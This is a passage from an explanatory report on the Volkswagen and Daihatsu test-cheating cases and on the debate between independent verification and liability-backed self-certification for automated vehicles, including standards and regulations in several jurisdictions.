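| Central San Francisco | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

The route through central Los Angeles was almost the same one that engineers had used to develop the official test cycle. Cars A and B passed easily on the rollers but emitted about 20 times the limit on this route.

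Car B also made a round trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. On flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres per hour, they dropped below the limit.

The equipment and two occupants made the cars heavier than they were in the official test, and some routes were steep, which could explain part of the gap. But the engines were already warm at the start of each road test, which should have reduced emissions, and the portable analyser's nitrogen oxide reading was within 20 per cent of CARB's instruments on the official cycle. Car C carried even more extra weight but stayed close to the limit on every route except the mountain road.

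Thompson and colleagues could not tell from the exhaust why cars A and B did so badly. For car B, they listed possible causes that included a catalyst that was too small and a plan to inject less urea so that drivers could refill the urea tank less often. They warned against drawing general conclusions from three vehicles and did not name the makes. After the EPA accused Volkswagen, the university confirmed in WVU Today (2015) that cars A and B were Volkswagens.

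### Eighteen months of false explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. The company set up a task force, and in April its members briefed a senior manager on the fines Volkswagen might face if US regulators found the defeat device. Managers decided to appear cooperative while keeping the software secret.

CARB worked with the EPA to find the cause of the high emissions. Its staff ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. In October 2014 Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. The company also recalled cars for a software update, which it described as an improvement. The update included the steering-wheel check, which helped the cars detect tests more precisely. The update did not remove the cause of the high emissions, and in August 2015 officials were still asking about the difference between laboratory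 and road emissions.

By then the regulators had threatened to refuse certificates for Volkswagen's 2016 models, which would have kept them off the US market. Managers approved a script that would continue the concealment at a meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015. An employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers than on the road. On 3 September a senior manager formally admitted the defeat device but pretended he had only just learned of it. The EPA issued its notice on 18 September.

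CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* shows that the first notice covered only four-cylinder cars. In November the EPA extended its accusations to the 3.0-litre engines. Volkswagen denied them the same day, but Audi admitted to one defeat device on 19 November, when EPA officials questioned its representatives.

About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of them after a company lawyer hinted that they should do so before an order to preserve evidence took effect. The company later recovered many of the files. An outside checker who relied on the maker's documents would have risked missing deleted evidence, but the road measurements did not depend on those documents.

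### Penalties and trials

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* (2017) reports that the court imposed a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Civil penalties brought the total under the settlement to $4.3 billion. Including compensation, Volkswagen paid more than $20 billion in the United States, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). The software used to cheat the emissions tests was in about 585,000 cars sold there.

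IAV, an engineering company that helped design and test the software, agreed to pay a $35 million penalty in a settlement with the Justice Department. It was legally separate from Volkswagen, but Volkswagen owned half of it and was its largest customer.

Volkswagen also had to accept an outside compliance monitor for three years. The Justice Department chose the monitor from candidates the company proposed, and Volkswagen agreed not to employ the monitor or their firm for at least two years afterwards. The monitor's main job was to assess the company's ethics and compliance programme, not to test cars.

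The German trials continue. Trend's *Manažéri Volkswagenu sú vinní, súd v kauze Dieselgate rozhodol* reports that in May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison, one for four and a half years and the other for two years and seven months. The verdicts are under appeal. The last large trial opened in Braunschweig in late 2026 with six defendants. ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a higher court overturned Volkswagen's 2021 settlement with Audi's former chief executive.

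### What exposed Volkswagen

Independence alone does not explain the discovery, although independent testers are commonly credited with it. Cars A and B passed at CARB's laboratory, which was also independent of Volkswagen. A state agency employed the laboratory's staff, set their work and paid for it.

The university's team also changed the test conditions, which greatly affected the results for Car B. The same people, using the same analyser, measured 0.015 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the rollers and 0.809 in central Los Angeles, more than 50 times as much. Outside testers who had kept to the official cycle would have confirmed Volkswagen's results.

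Independent testing on ordinary roads was not enough to reveal Volkswagen's software. The Joint Research Centre had done such testing in Europe, but its findings led to work on better tests instead. In the United States, Volkswagen had to explain an odd measurement because regulators could refuse it permission to sell its cars.

CARB's power to withhold approval also had limits. In January 2015 it refused to approve the 2016 models with 3.0-litre engines until Audi confirmed that they did not share the problem. On 24 March Audi's staff falsely assured CARB that they did not, and CARB approved the cars the next day. CARB had road data that contradicted Volkswagen's answers about its smaller engines, but the West Virginia study had not included Audi's larger ones.

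Luck also contributed. The ICCT asked for two urea-equipped cars and one with a NOx trap, and two of the three happened to be Volkswagens. In his slides, Thiruvengadam credited "serendipity" with a major role. The admission in August 2015 also depended on an employee who disobeyed instructions. Outside researchers later traced the mechanism in the engine software, but only after they knew there was something to look for.

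### New tests and the remaining gap

Soon after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told all carmakers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its own confirmatory testing, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. These checks addressed the weakness Volkswagen had exploited, provided that carmakers could not predict them.

The European Union was already planning a road test. A European Commission working group had considered two promising options, a randomly generated laboratory cycle and a drive on public roads with portable equipment. ICCT (2014) published data from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips totalling more than 6,400 kilometres, including the American measurements. The EU adopted the road test, and from September 2017 new models had to pass it as well as a laboratory test. Traffic, weather and route vary on the road, so there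 is no fixed speed schedule for a car's software to match.

At first, the road test allowed a car to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. The test also covers only set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a maker could still let the exhaust cleaning weaken outside them.

Volkswagen's software accounted for only part of the difference between laboratory and road emissions. Research that ICCT (2017) publicised estimated that light-duty diesel vehicles in 11 major markets emitted, in real use, an average of 2.3 times the limit they had met in the laboratory. Some makers had cheated, and others may have tuned their cars to the test.

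Courts may treat tuning a car to a test differently from programming it to recognise the test. In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on claims against Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and the group that makes Peugeots and Citroëns. The claimants argued that a car's emissions should barely differ inside and outside the test. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) reports that the judge rejected this and required proof that the maker intended the car to behave differently when it recognised the test, or had some other impermissible purpose. The court found defeat devices in some Mercedes, Peugeot and Citroën vehicles, but none in the Fords, Renaults and Nissans it examined. Appeals are likely, but under this ruling a maker that tuned a car to the test without an impermissible purpose would not have installed a defeat device.

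### Daihatsu's altered crash tests

In April 2023 Daihatsu admitted that it had altered car doors for side-impact tests. When a side airbag inflates, it can break the door's plastic lining and leave a sharp edge that injures the person in the seat. Daihatsu cut a notch into the lining of the test cars to reduce that risk, but the cars it sold to customers had no notch (Insurance Journal, 2023). Daihatsu (2023) counted 88,123 cars without the notch, most sold as the Toyota Yaris Ativ and the rest as the Perodua Axia in Malaysia.

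These cars needed type approval, which depended on the test. Daihatsu developed the cars and handled the certification tests, while Toyota applied for approval of the models it sold under its own name. According to WapCar, the standard was the United Nations rule on side impacts, R95. The test record was false because it described the tested car as a production car, which it was not.

Daihatsu learned of the altered doors from a whistleblower's internal report, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota-Affiliate Daihatsu Rigged Safety Test for 88,000 Cars* (2023). The company informed the authorities and stopped shipments. It then reviewed its other certification work and found a second case within weeks. For a side-impact test against a pole, it had submitted results from the passenger's side of two hybrid models, the Daihatsu Rocky and the Toyota Raize, when the rules required results from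 the driver's side.

Daihatsu then asked an outside committee to investigate. According to The Sun Daily, its members were a former president of the Tokyo District Court, who chaired it, another lawyer, and a former transport ministry official who had run the ministry's engineering and safety department. In December 2023 the committee reported 174 further irregularities across 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). The earliest dated from 1989, and they became more frequent from 2014 (Fortune, 2023). Toyota said it had taken more models from other makers since 2013, and that this might have burdened Daihatsu.

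For crash tests of three commercial models, Daihatsu rigged the airbags to go off on a timer, according to Jiji Press' *ダイハツの型式指定取り消し 認証不正、トラック3車種* (2024). A timer inflates the airbag at the right moment in a planned crash even if the car's own sensors would have reacted too late, so the test could not show whether the sensors worked.

Besides falsifying paperwork, Daihatsu presented altered cars to the state testing body, according to the Japanese transport ministry's order to the company, *自動車の型式指定申請に係る違反の是正命令* (MLIT, 2024). The examiners were independent of Daihatsu, but they tested the altered cars it gave them.

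The ministry then carried out its own inspection. Between 21 December 2023 and 9 January 2024, its inspectors confirmed the 142 cases that Daihatsu had reported for the Japanese market and found 14 more, according to MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に関する国土交通省の対応について* (2024). Nine of these were improper alterations to test cars and five involved the wrong test equipment. The committee, which Daihatsu had commissioned, had uncovered most of the problem, but in less than three weeks inspectors with legal authority found cases that it or the company had missed. The ministry revoked the approvals of the three commercial models with the timed airbags, a step Japan had taken against only two other companies, Hino in 2022 and Toyota Industries in 2023.

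The road tests that exposed Volkswagen would not have exposed Daihatsu, because the difference in its door lining mattered only in a crash. Repeating the crash test on a car from a dealer might not have raised suspicion either, since Daihatsu reported that its own retests with the correct parts met the standard. Someone would have had to compare the parts in the test car with those in cars on sale. That comparison would not have exposed Volkswagen, whose test cars and customers' cars carried the same software.

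The ministry retested every affected model except one still in development. MLIT's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に係る基準適合性の確認結果について* (2024) reports that 42 of the 45 models met the standards. The other three, the truck versions of the commercial models that had already lost their approvals, failed the standard for fuel leaks after a rear collision. In December 2023 Daihatsu had told the ministry that only one of its 142 reported cases, concerning whether doors would unlock after a side collision, might involve a breach of a standard.

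## The case for independent checking of automated driving

Volkswagen misled official testers about exhaust emissions, and Daihatsu misled them about crash protection. Engineers and safety advocates who want outside checks on automated driving argue that driving software is harder to test than emissions or crash protection, and that its developers have strong reasons to hurry. Some want IV&V as NASA practises it, while others want a public test programme or a licensing panel. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who drafted a leading safety standard, would let makers certify themselves against standards that call for an independent assessor.

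### Why developers' own tests may not be enough

No practical set of tests can cover all the situations an automated car will meet. Because these systems are complex, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, requires makers to document how they made the system safe as well as pass tests. It suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A single vehicle would have to drive nonstop for more than 1,100 years to reach 10 million hours.

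Even one driving situation has too many variations to test them all. Suppose a tester studies a pedestrian crossing in front of a car and varies eight conditions, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's clothing, the street lighting and the rain. With five values for each condition, there are 5^8 = 390,625 combinations. At five minutes each, running them all once would take about 3.7 years of continuous testing.

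Someone therefore has to choose which tests to run and argue that the results hold for the rest. Advocates of outside checking think developers are badly placed to do this because they are judging their own work and need the product to succeed. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that companies were under "tremendous financial and competitive pressure" to deploy quickly. He said that, with almost no rules on the driving software itself, they had an incentive to cut corners and hope for good luck until the next round of funding.

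Koopman also argued that these systems cope badly with anything outside their training. He cited robotaxis that ran over fire hoses in use and one that hit a stopped bus in San Francisco. Those examples are from 2023 and are weak evidence of how reliable current robotaxis are, but his point about incentives does not depend on them.

There is some evidence that a developer of automated cars will mislead officials. Guidehouse Insights' *Self-Certification of Transportation Safety Is Bound to Fail*, a commentary from a consultancy, cites Cruise, which ran robotaxis in San Francisco. After a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian whom a human driver had already struck, California regulators determined that the company had withheld crucial information, and they suspended its driverless permit. Cruise concealed facts about a crash rather than gaming a test, but it concealed them from the officials who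 decided whether it could operate.

Advocates cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as evidence that a large carmaker may cheat despite the risk to its reputation. The case is weaker evidence about how long such cheating could last in automated driving, because drivers could not see the extra nitrogen oxides, whereas an unsafe robotaxi's crashes are visible. The comparison works best for dangers that arise rarely, such as a pedestrian in unusual clothing on an unlit road, because a maker might expect these to stay hidden for years.

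### What the advocates propose

The call for IV&V came from the software testing profession. In *What IoT and Embedded Device Testers Can Learn*, Jon Hagar drew lessons from the Volkswagen scandal for people who test software built into devices. He described IV&V as an extra level of assurance from the space industry with a proven record when done correctly. Because self-driving cars use AI and have features that are hard to test, he wrote, "maybe IV&V should be more strongly considered". His recommendation is cautious, and the small studies of IV&V's effect on software quality have given mixed results.

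Hagar put as much weight on field testing. He thought the engineers who exposed Volkswagen succeeded partly because they were exploring without knowing exactly what they would find. He also listed other remedies, including uniform standards, better regulation, ethics training and protection for whistleblowers, but did not judge how well they would work. The Daihatsu case supports protecting whistleblowers, since one inside the company revealed the altered doors.

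Koopman said that long-term safety needs independent oversight through a combination of regulators, independent assessment and access to the courts. He asked Congress for a more modest rule, under which manufacturers would certify their own conformance to standards the industry had already written. These included ISO 26262 on electronic faults, ISO 21448 on hazards that arise without a fault, and UL 4600 on automated vehicles as a whole. He reported that companies did not claim to follow these standards and that some rejected them.

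Koopman also argued that official approval can help automakers. Mercedes-Benz introduced its Level 3 system in Europe before the United States, and he attributed this to a UN rule that let the company obtain certification before putting the car on the road. Koopman wrote the original proposal for UL 4600, a role he disclosed to the subcommittee, so he has a professional interest in its adoption.

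In *Independent validation will help AVs meet higher safety standards* (2018), Matthew Colford suggested that regulators start by independently validating the 100 most common driving scenarios, such as merging onto a freeway. The first tests could run in simulation, which makes them easy to repeat and expand. Developers would help choose the scenarios but would not have to share the ones they used in training. Colford was head of policy at Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software for automated vehicles and could gain business from such a programme.

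Colford warned that self-certification might lead engineers to rely too heavily on a limited set of test requirements. A published list of 100 scenarios could have the same effect. He treated the list as a minimum, which makes sense because a car that cannot merge safely should not be on a freeway. But a car that passed would still need further checks, because its developers could have tuned it to the list.

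In Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road*, Jason Levine, the executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer advocacy group, proposed a stronger check in the form of a licence with several stages. A panel of outside experts would examine a developer's test scenarios, the scope of its simulations and its compliance with safety criteria, and then decide whether the planned road tests could go ahead. Developers would pay fees to a public licensing authority, which would fund the panel, so they would not hire the reviewers themselves.

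Guidehouse Insights wanted regulators to approve automated vehicles before release and developers to share complete data on abnormal events. Its main example is the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing had certified modified control systems as safe. But US aviation relies only partly on self-certification, because the regulator approves each aircraft type while delegating much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. The crashes are therefore also a warning that approval systems can come to depend on the companies they check.

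### The assessor in ISO 26262 and UL 4600

The industry's own standards already require some independence. ISO 26262 covers safety-related electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It grades hazards from A to D, with D the most serious, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. The higher the grade, the more independent the reviewers have to be:

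- At **I0**, a review is advisable but optional. If it takes place, the reviewer must be someone other than the author.
- At **I1**, someone other than the author must carry out the review.
- At **I2**, the reviewer must not report to the same direct superior as the author.
- At **I3**, the reviewer must be independent of the department that did the work, in management, resources and authority to release the product.

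The 2018 edition also calls for an overall functional safety assessment, with a required independence of I0 for grade B, I2 for grade C and I3 for grade D. The assessor examines the hazard analysis, the safety plan, the documents the plan requires and the results of earlier reviews. The assessor can recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection, but the company decides whether to release the product.

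Even at I3, the highest level of independence in ISO 26262, the assessor can be an employee of the carmaker. A carmaker can therefore satisfy the standard with internal IV&V, in which the checkers have their own managers and budget but work for the same company as the developers. IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, requires an independent organisation at its highest level. Internal IV&V protects checkers from a project manager who wants to meet a deadline, but it would have protected them less well at Volkswagen, where the head of engine development for the brand supported the cheating.

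ISO 26262 also leaves out much of what makes automated driving dangerous. It deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a computer that sends a wrong command. The Uber car in Tempe had no such malfunction. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, including missed detections and foreseeable misuse.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case for an automated vehicle. The developer writes and audits the safety case, and an independent assessor then checks the result against the standard. The assessor reads the safety case and its supporting evidence, looks for topics the developer has left out, and can refuse to find that the case conforms. As with ISO 26262, the assessor may work for the developer if the developer can show that the assessor is independent enough.

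UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving performance and no benchmarks for road tests. The developer decides what level of safety to aim for and has to justify it. An assessor could object that a safety case for night driving relies on daytime tests, but would have more trouble noticing that the developer had deleted its failed runs, because the developer supplies the evidence. An unfavourable assessment stops a company from operating only if a law or a contract gives it that effect. Koopman testified in 2023 that even California did not require conformance to any industry safety standard.

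### Checking one claim from requirement to road

To see what full IV&V would add, suppose a company claims that its robotaxi yields to pedestrians at night, and an IV&V team has access to the company's documents, code, data and vehicles.

The team would first turn the claim into something measurable. The EU regulation offers a starting point. In towns, an automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. The regulation also gives the shortest warning time within which a vehicle must still be able to avoid someone who enters its path. Its published values fit the following formula:

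minimum time to collision = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the strongest braking the vehicle can achieve (6 m/s² for an ordinary car), ρ is the time it needs to start braking (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the result is 1.64 seconds, during which the car would cover about 27 metres. If a wet road halved the braking, the time would rise to 3.03 seconds and the distance to about 50 metres. If a company required its sensors to detect pedestrians 30 metres away at night, that would be enough on a dry road but far too little on a wet one. Ordinary verification would not catch this, because the software would meet the 30-metre requirement.

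At this stage, the team would detect whether the company had chosen easy test conditions by comparing its definitions with the planned service area and hours. For example, the company may have defined "night" as dry evenings on well-lit streets, while its taxis also serve unlit roads.

Next, the team would trace each requirement to the part of the system that meets it. In the Uber software, this would have exposed the gap in handling pedestrians away from a crosswalk. If a neural network meets the requirement, the team can instead examine its training data. The first signs of tuning to the test may appear there, such as recordings of the published test scenarios or of hundreds of runs with the same dummy.

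The team would search the code for unexplained functions, such as a routine that compares the car's position with the coordinates of a proving ground. They would find test recognition if an engineer had written it as a separate function, but probably not if the network had learned to respond differently to foam dummies. They would also record the exact software version so that they could later confirm that the taxis in service run the same one.

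The team could detect falsified records by comparing the company's test report with the raw files. Suppose the report lists 40 night runs without a collision, but the test car's storage holds recordings of 52. The company would have to explain the other 12. There may be an innocent reason, such as a failed camera, but the team could watch the recordings to check.

The team would then run their own tests. They might keep the lighting, speed and distance the same but change things that should not affect safety, such as the location, the make of dummy and the colour of its coat. Suppose the car avoids the dummy in all 40 of the company's runs but in only 31 of the team's 40. If the car were equally likely to fail in either set, the chance that all nine failures would fall in the team's runs is C(40,9) / C(80,9), or about 1 in 850. This would be strong evidence that the car performs worse outside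 the company's test. The cause could be tuning, test recognition or a developer's failure to consider coat colour, and the team would need to change one condition at a time to find out which.

The last step is to compare the tests with ordinary service. The team could measure how far from a pedestrian the taxis start to brake on real streets at night, and compare that with the same measurement on the track. A consistent gap could reveal test recognition that the code review had missed, much as the West Virginia road study revealed Volkswagen's. The company would hold most of the driving logs, so the team would also want a source the company does not control, such as roadside cameras. Comparing the sensors and software on the test car with those on taxis in service would reveal whether the company had altered the test car, as Daihatsu did.

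This example gives the team everything it asks for. A team with a limited budget would have to skip some steps.

### How far the law has gone

None of the EU, UN, British and Chinese rules requires a team that follows the software through development, as NASA's team does. They rely mainly on officials who review the maker's documents and run or watch a limited number of tests.

| Rules | Who tests | Who audits | Published scenarios |
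|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force | The maker, then the approval authority or its technical service | The authority or its technical service, plus the maker's internal auditors | Yes, many with numerical values |
| UN Regulation No. 185, not yet in force | The maker, then an assessor who runs confirmatory tests | The approval authority | Kinds of situation, without fixed test procedures |
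| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, not fully implemented | Left to regulations under the Act | Left to regulations, with government inspectors for incidents | None in the Act |
| China's pilot scheme | The maker, while officials supervise | A technical body that the industry ministry appoints | Yes, in national standards |

The European Union's 2022 regulation covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between two hubs, and in car parks where they park themselves. A national approval authority may use a technical service, a test organisation acting on its behalf. The maker submits a formal documentation package but may keep its confidential analyses, which officials can inspect at its offices. The officials' review consists of spot checks, and they must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They also audit the maker's safety management system, which must be recertified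 at least every three years.

The authority or its technical service must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, which simulation cannot replace. The regulation lists these tests, including a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. It also lists pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk among the situations makers should consider, which might have prompted Uber's engineers to plan for one. A dishonest maker could tune its cars to the published tests. To limit this, the authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, and the maker must show that the vehicle is also safe in untested conditions.

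Two clauses apply directly to the methods Volkswagen and Daihatsu used. One requires a maker to declare every automated driving function in the vehicle, whether enabled or disabled, and the other requires it to document any change it makes to the system for a test. A hidden routine that recognises tests, or a specially prepared test car, would therefore break the rules. But Volkswagen was also obliged to describe its software to US regulators and did not, so clauses like these help mainly after someone finds the deception.

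The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed tests for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Until then, makers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year in the EU under a special scheme, and the Commission is lifting the cap for valet parking first. The tests specify where to place an obstacle, for instance within a metre of where a ramp's slope becomes constant. The maker chooses the smallest person the system must detect, so a larger minimum size would make the tests easier. The authority sets the pass criteria and can request extra scenarios.

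In November 2026, three European Parliament committees backed a proposal for EU countries to recognise each other's authorisations for testing and deploying automated vehicles, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*. The proposal would also set common minimum requirements. If these are weak, a manufacturer could apply in the country with the least demanding checkers. Parliament expected to vote on its negotiating position in December.

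The UN forum on vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the formal process takes longer for UN Regulation No. 185, which is intended for countries that use type approval. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. They adopt it automatically after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

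The companion text, a global technical regulation, binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the global text is open to countries outside the type-approval system, including the United States, China and Canada. Both texts call for makers to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under the UN regulation, an approval authority reviews the safety case, while countries that adopt the global text may designate another assessor.

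Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said that the texts rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This reduces the incentive to tune a car to a fixed test, but it also makes the decision depend more on documents the maker writes, so a false or selective record could do more damage.

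In the spring, the drafters were still working out how assessors should choose confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an explanation that the European Commission proposed in April. Assessors could draw scenarios from the claims in the safety case and test inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions for which the maker designed the system. They could also run tests in simulation. The engineering society SAE proposed letting assessors ask for evidence on situations missing from the maker's tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Without this power, a maker could gain by leaving out of the file the scenarios its system handles worst.

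Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it commits a crime if it falsifies or withholds safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. This offence addresses falsified records and software that secretly recognises tests more directly than a technical test can, although someone would still have to discover the deception before prosecutors could act.

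The Act leaves the details of testing to later regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026 and implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

Under a pilot scheme that China began in November 2023, a carmaker writes a plan for testing and safety assessment, which the industry and public security ministries must confirm. The carmaker then carries out the plan while provincial and city officials supervise, and the industry ministry has a technical body review the plan and results. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models, for certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

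China's national standards published since 2022 describe scenarios for track and road tests, so developers can prepare for the tests, as they can in the EU. The ministry has also been preparing a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, and Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that China might adopt the UN's global text. Under the pilot scheme, how far the results can be trusted depends on how closely officials supervise the maker's tests. Daihatsu's record suggests that officials would need to inspect the vehicle as well as watch it drive.

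## The case for self-certification backed by liability

The United States lets manufacturers certify the safety of their own vehicles, and regulators and courts deal with failures afterwards. Supporters of this system argue that a company that pays for its own crashes has stronger reasons to be honest than one that only has to satisfy an examiner.

### Nobody to cheat but itself

Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had advised Google's self-driving car project, made this argument within weeks of the Volkswagen scandal in *What does the VW Scandal mean for Robocars?*, a post on his blog, 4brad. He expected the scandal to make people doubt self-certification, but thought that would be the wrong lesson. Volkswagen had cheated on a government certification process, so if anything the case reduced trust in government certification.

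Templeton predicted that makers of driverless cars would insure their own fleets, at least while the software was driving. They might buy reinsurance against very large claims, but he expected the contracts to exclude fraud. Such a company would bear the cost of every accident and have "nobody to cheat but themselves". Volkswagen was in a different position because its software helped it sell cars while other people breathed the nitrogen oxides.

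He added that a company that lied on a safety certificate could face punitive damages on top of ordinary compensation. He thought companies were much more likely to cheat in ways that pleased customers, for example by letting a car break traffic laws to arrive sooner or letting it stop where it should not.

### What the industry wants

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association represents Waymo, Zoox, Volkswagen's American subsidiary and about 30 other companies. Its chief executive put its case to a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (Farrah, 2026). More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, and he called human behaviour the most common factor in fatal crashes. Automated cars do not drive drunk, tired or distracted, and he cited crash records that favour Waymo. If he is right, an approval process that delays a safer vehicle leads to more deaths.

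Farrah illustrated the possible benefit with a study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The study estimated that replacing 1.3 per cent of California's drivers with automated vehicles could have prevented 411 deaths between 2020 and 2022, and that replacing 13 per cent could have prevented 1,342. Ten times as many replacements would save only about three times as many lives, so the study seems to assume that automated vehicles would replace the most dangerous drivers first, though robotaxi companies cannot choose their customers that way.

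The association wants automated vehicles to remain subject to the same self-certification and recalls as other cars. It also wants Congress to require every company that deploys them commercially to write a safety case and hand it over on request. Farrah listed six things the safety case should contain, including the engineering methods and the evidence behind the maker's claims, but not an outside assessor's opinion.

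Supporters can also point to how quickly driving software changes. A car's crash structure stays the same for years, while a developer may release new software many times a year. If an authority had to approve each release, fixes for known dangers might be delayed. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Waymo did not need a federal regulator's approval to correct the software, but it had not needed approval to release the earlier version either.

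An authority would also need a test for approving vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, acknowledged in the Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned rules, that there is "no uniform approach" to assessing automated vehicles. A hasty official test might measure the wrong things and encourage developers to tune their cars to pass it.

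A reader called JackC disagreed in a comment under Templeton's post, arguing that self-certification could work where a detailed standard defines what the product must do, but that without one it was "simply an illusion of compliance". His objection weakens Templeton's point about punitive damages, because a maker cannot lie about meeting a driving standard that does not exist. A court would need other evidence of deliberate deception.

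Developers also know their systems better than outsiders do, which may be a reason to leave the testing to them. The West Virginia engineers found Volkswagen's excess emissions without inside knowledge, but they could not explain the cause, and a car's driving is much harder to measure than its exhaust.

### How well the Volkswagen comparison holds

Templeton was right that Volkswagen deceived a government process. But Volkswagen ran much of the testing itself and signed for the results, so the case also counts against trusting a maker's own tests. The fraud came to light after regulators threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models. NHTSA cannot withhold approval of a new car in this way, although it can force a recall.

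His stronger point is that people injured in crashes are better able to sue than people harmed by emissions. Someone who developed asthma near a busy road could not show which cars had caused it, while someone hit by a robotaxi can usually identify the operator, whose own recordings may show what happened. A company that gamed a safety test would therefore expect more lawsuits than one that gamed an emissions test.

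The risk of being sued by injured customers did not stop Daihatsu from falsifying crash tests. However, 42 of the 45 models that the Japanese government retested met the standards. Fear of real injuries may have kept the cars sound even though staff took shortcuts with the tests. The standards may also have been easy to meet, in which case the retests are weak evidence of the company's motives.

### When damages fall short of the harm

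Liability gives a company the right incentive only if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a crash does harm worth *h*, a court would award damages *d*, and the company would have to pay them with probability *q*. If the company's expected cost per crash, *q* × *d*, is less than *h*, it will spend too little on safety.

Suppose a fault in handling unlit roads causes one death every two years, and repairing it would cost $3 million a year. If the company always paid $10 million per death, the fault would cost it $5 million a year, so the repair would save money. If it paid in only half the cases, because some families never sued or could not prove the fault, the fault would cost it $2.5 million a year, which is less than the repair.

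Punitive damages could close this gap. Doubling the award would bring the expected cost back to $5 million, and in general the multiplier has to be 1/*q*. But courts usually reserve punitive damages for serious misconduct, and the proof that a company hid a fault is likely to be in its own files, where employees can delete it. Volkswagen's employees deleted thousands of documents. Templeton also conceded that the pain of an injury can exceed what a court awards.

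A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the start-up's own expected loss is only 1 per cent of $50 million, or $500,000. If the start-up will run out of money unless it launches by spring, launching an unsafe car may look like its best option.

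Templeton wrote on 4brad that a small sensor company might lie about a part's reliability to win a sale it badly needed, since it could not pay the damages if the part failed. Large carmakers protect themselves by buying only from large suppliers, which take responsibility for the smaller companies' parts. A start-up that runs its own robotaxis may have no larger company to take responsibility for it.

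The law could require such a company to carry enough insurance. With money at stake, the insurer might send experts to examine the cars, so liability could lead to outside checking. But if the policy excluded fraud, as Templeton expected of reinsurance, the insurer would have less reason to look for a gamed test.

### Buyers who gain from gamed tests

Customers can also discipline a dishonest company by refusing to buy from it. In *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, Reynaert and Sallee (2016) examined why this failed with fuel-economy ratings in Europe. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people must meet targets based on it.

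The European Union announced a limit on cars' carbon emissions in 2007 and made it law in 2009. Several countries also began taxing cars based on their emissions. All these policies relied on the same laboratory test, which also supplied the ratings on showroom fuel-economy labels. Reynaert and Sallee compared the official ratings with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers used over twelve years.

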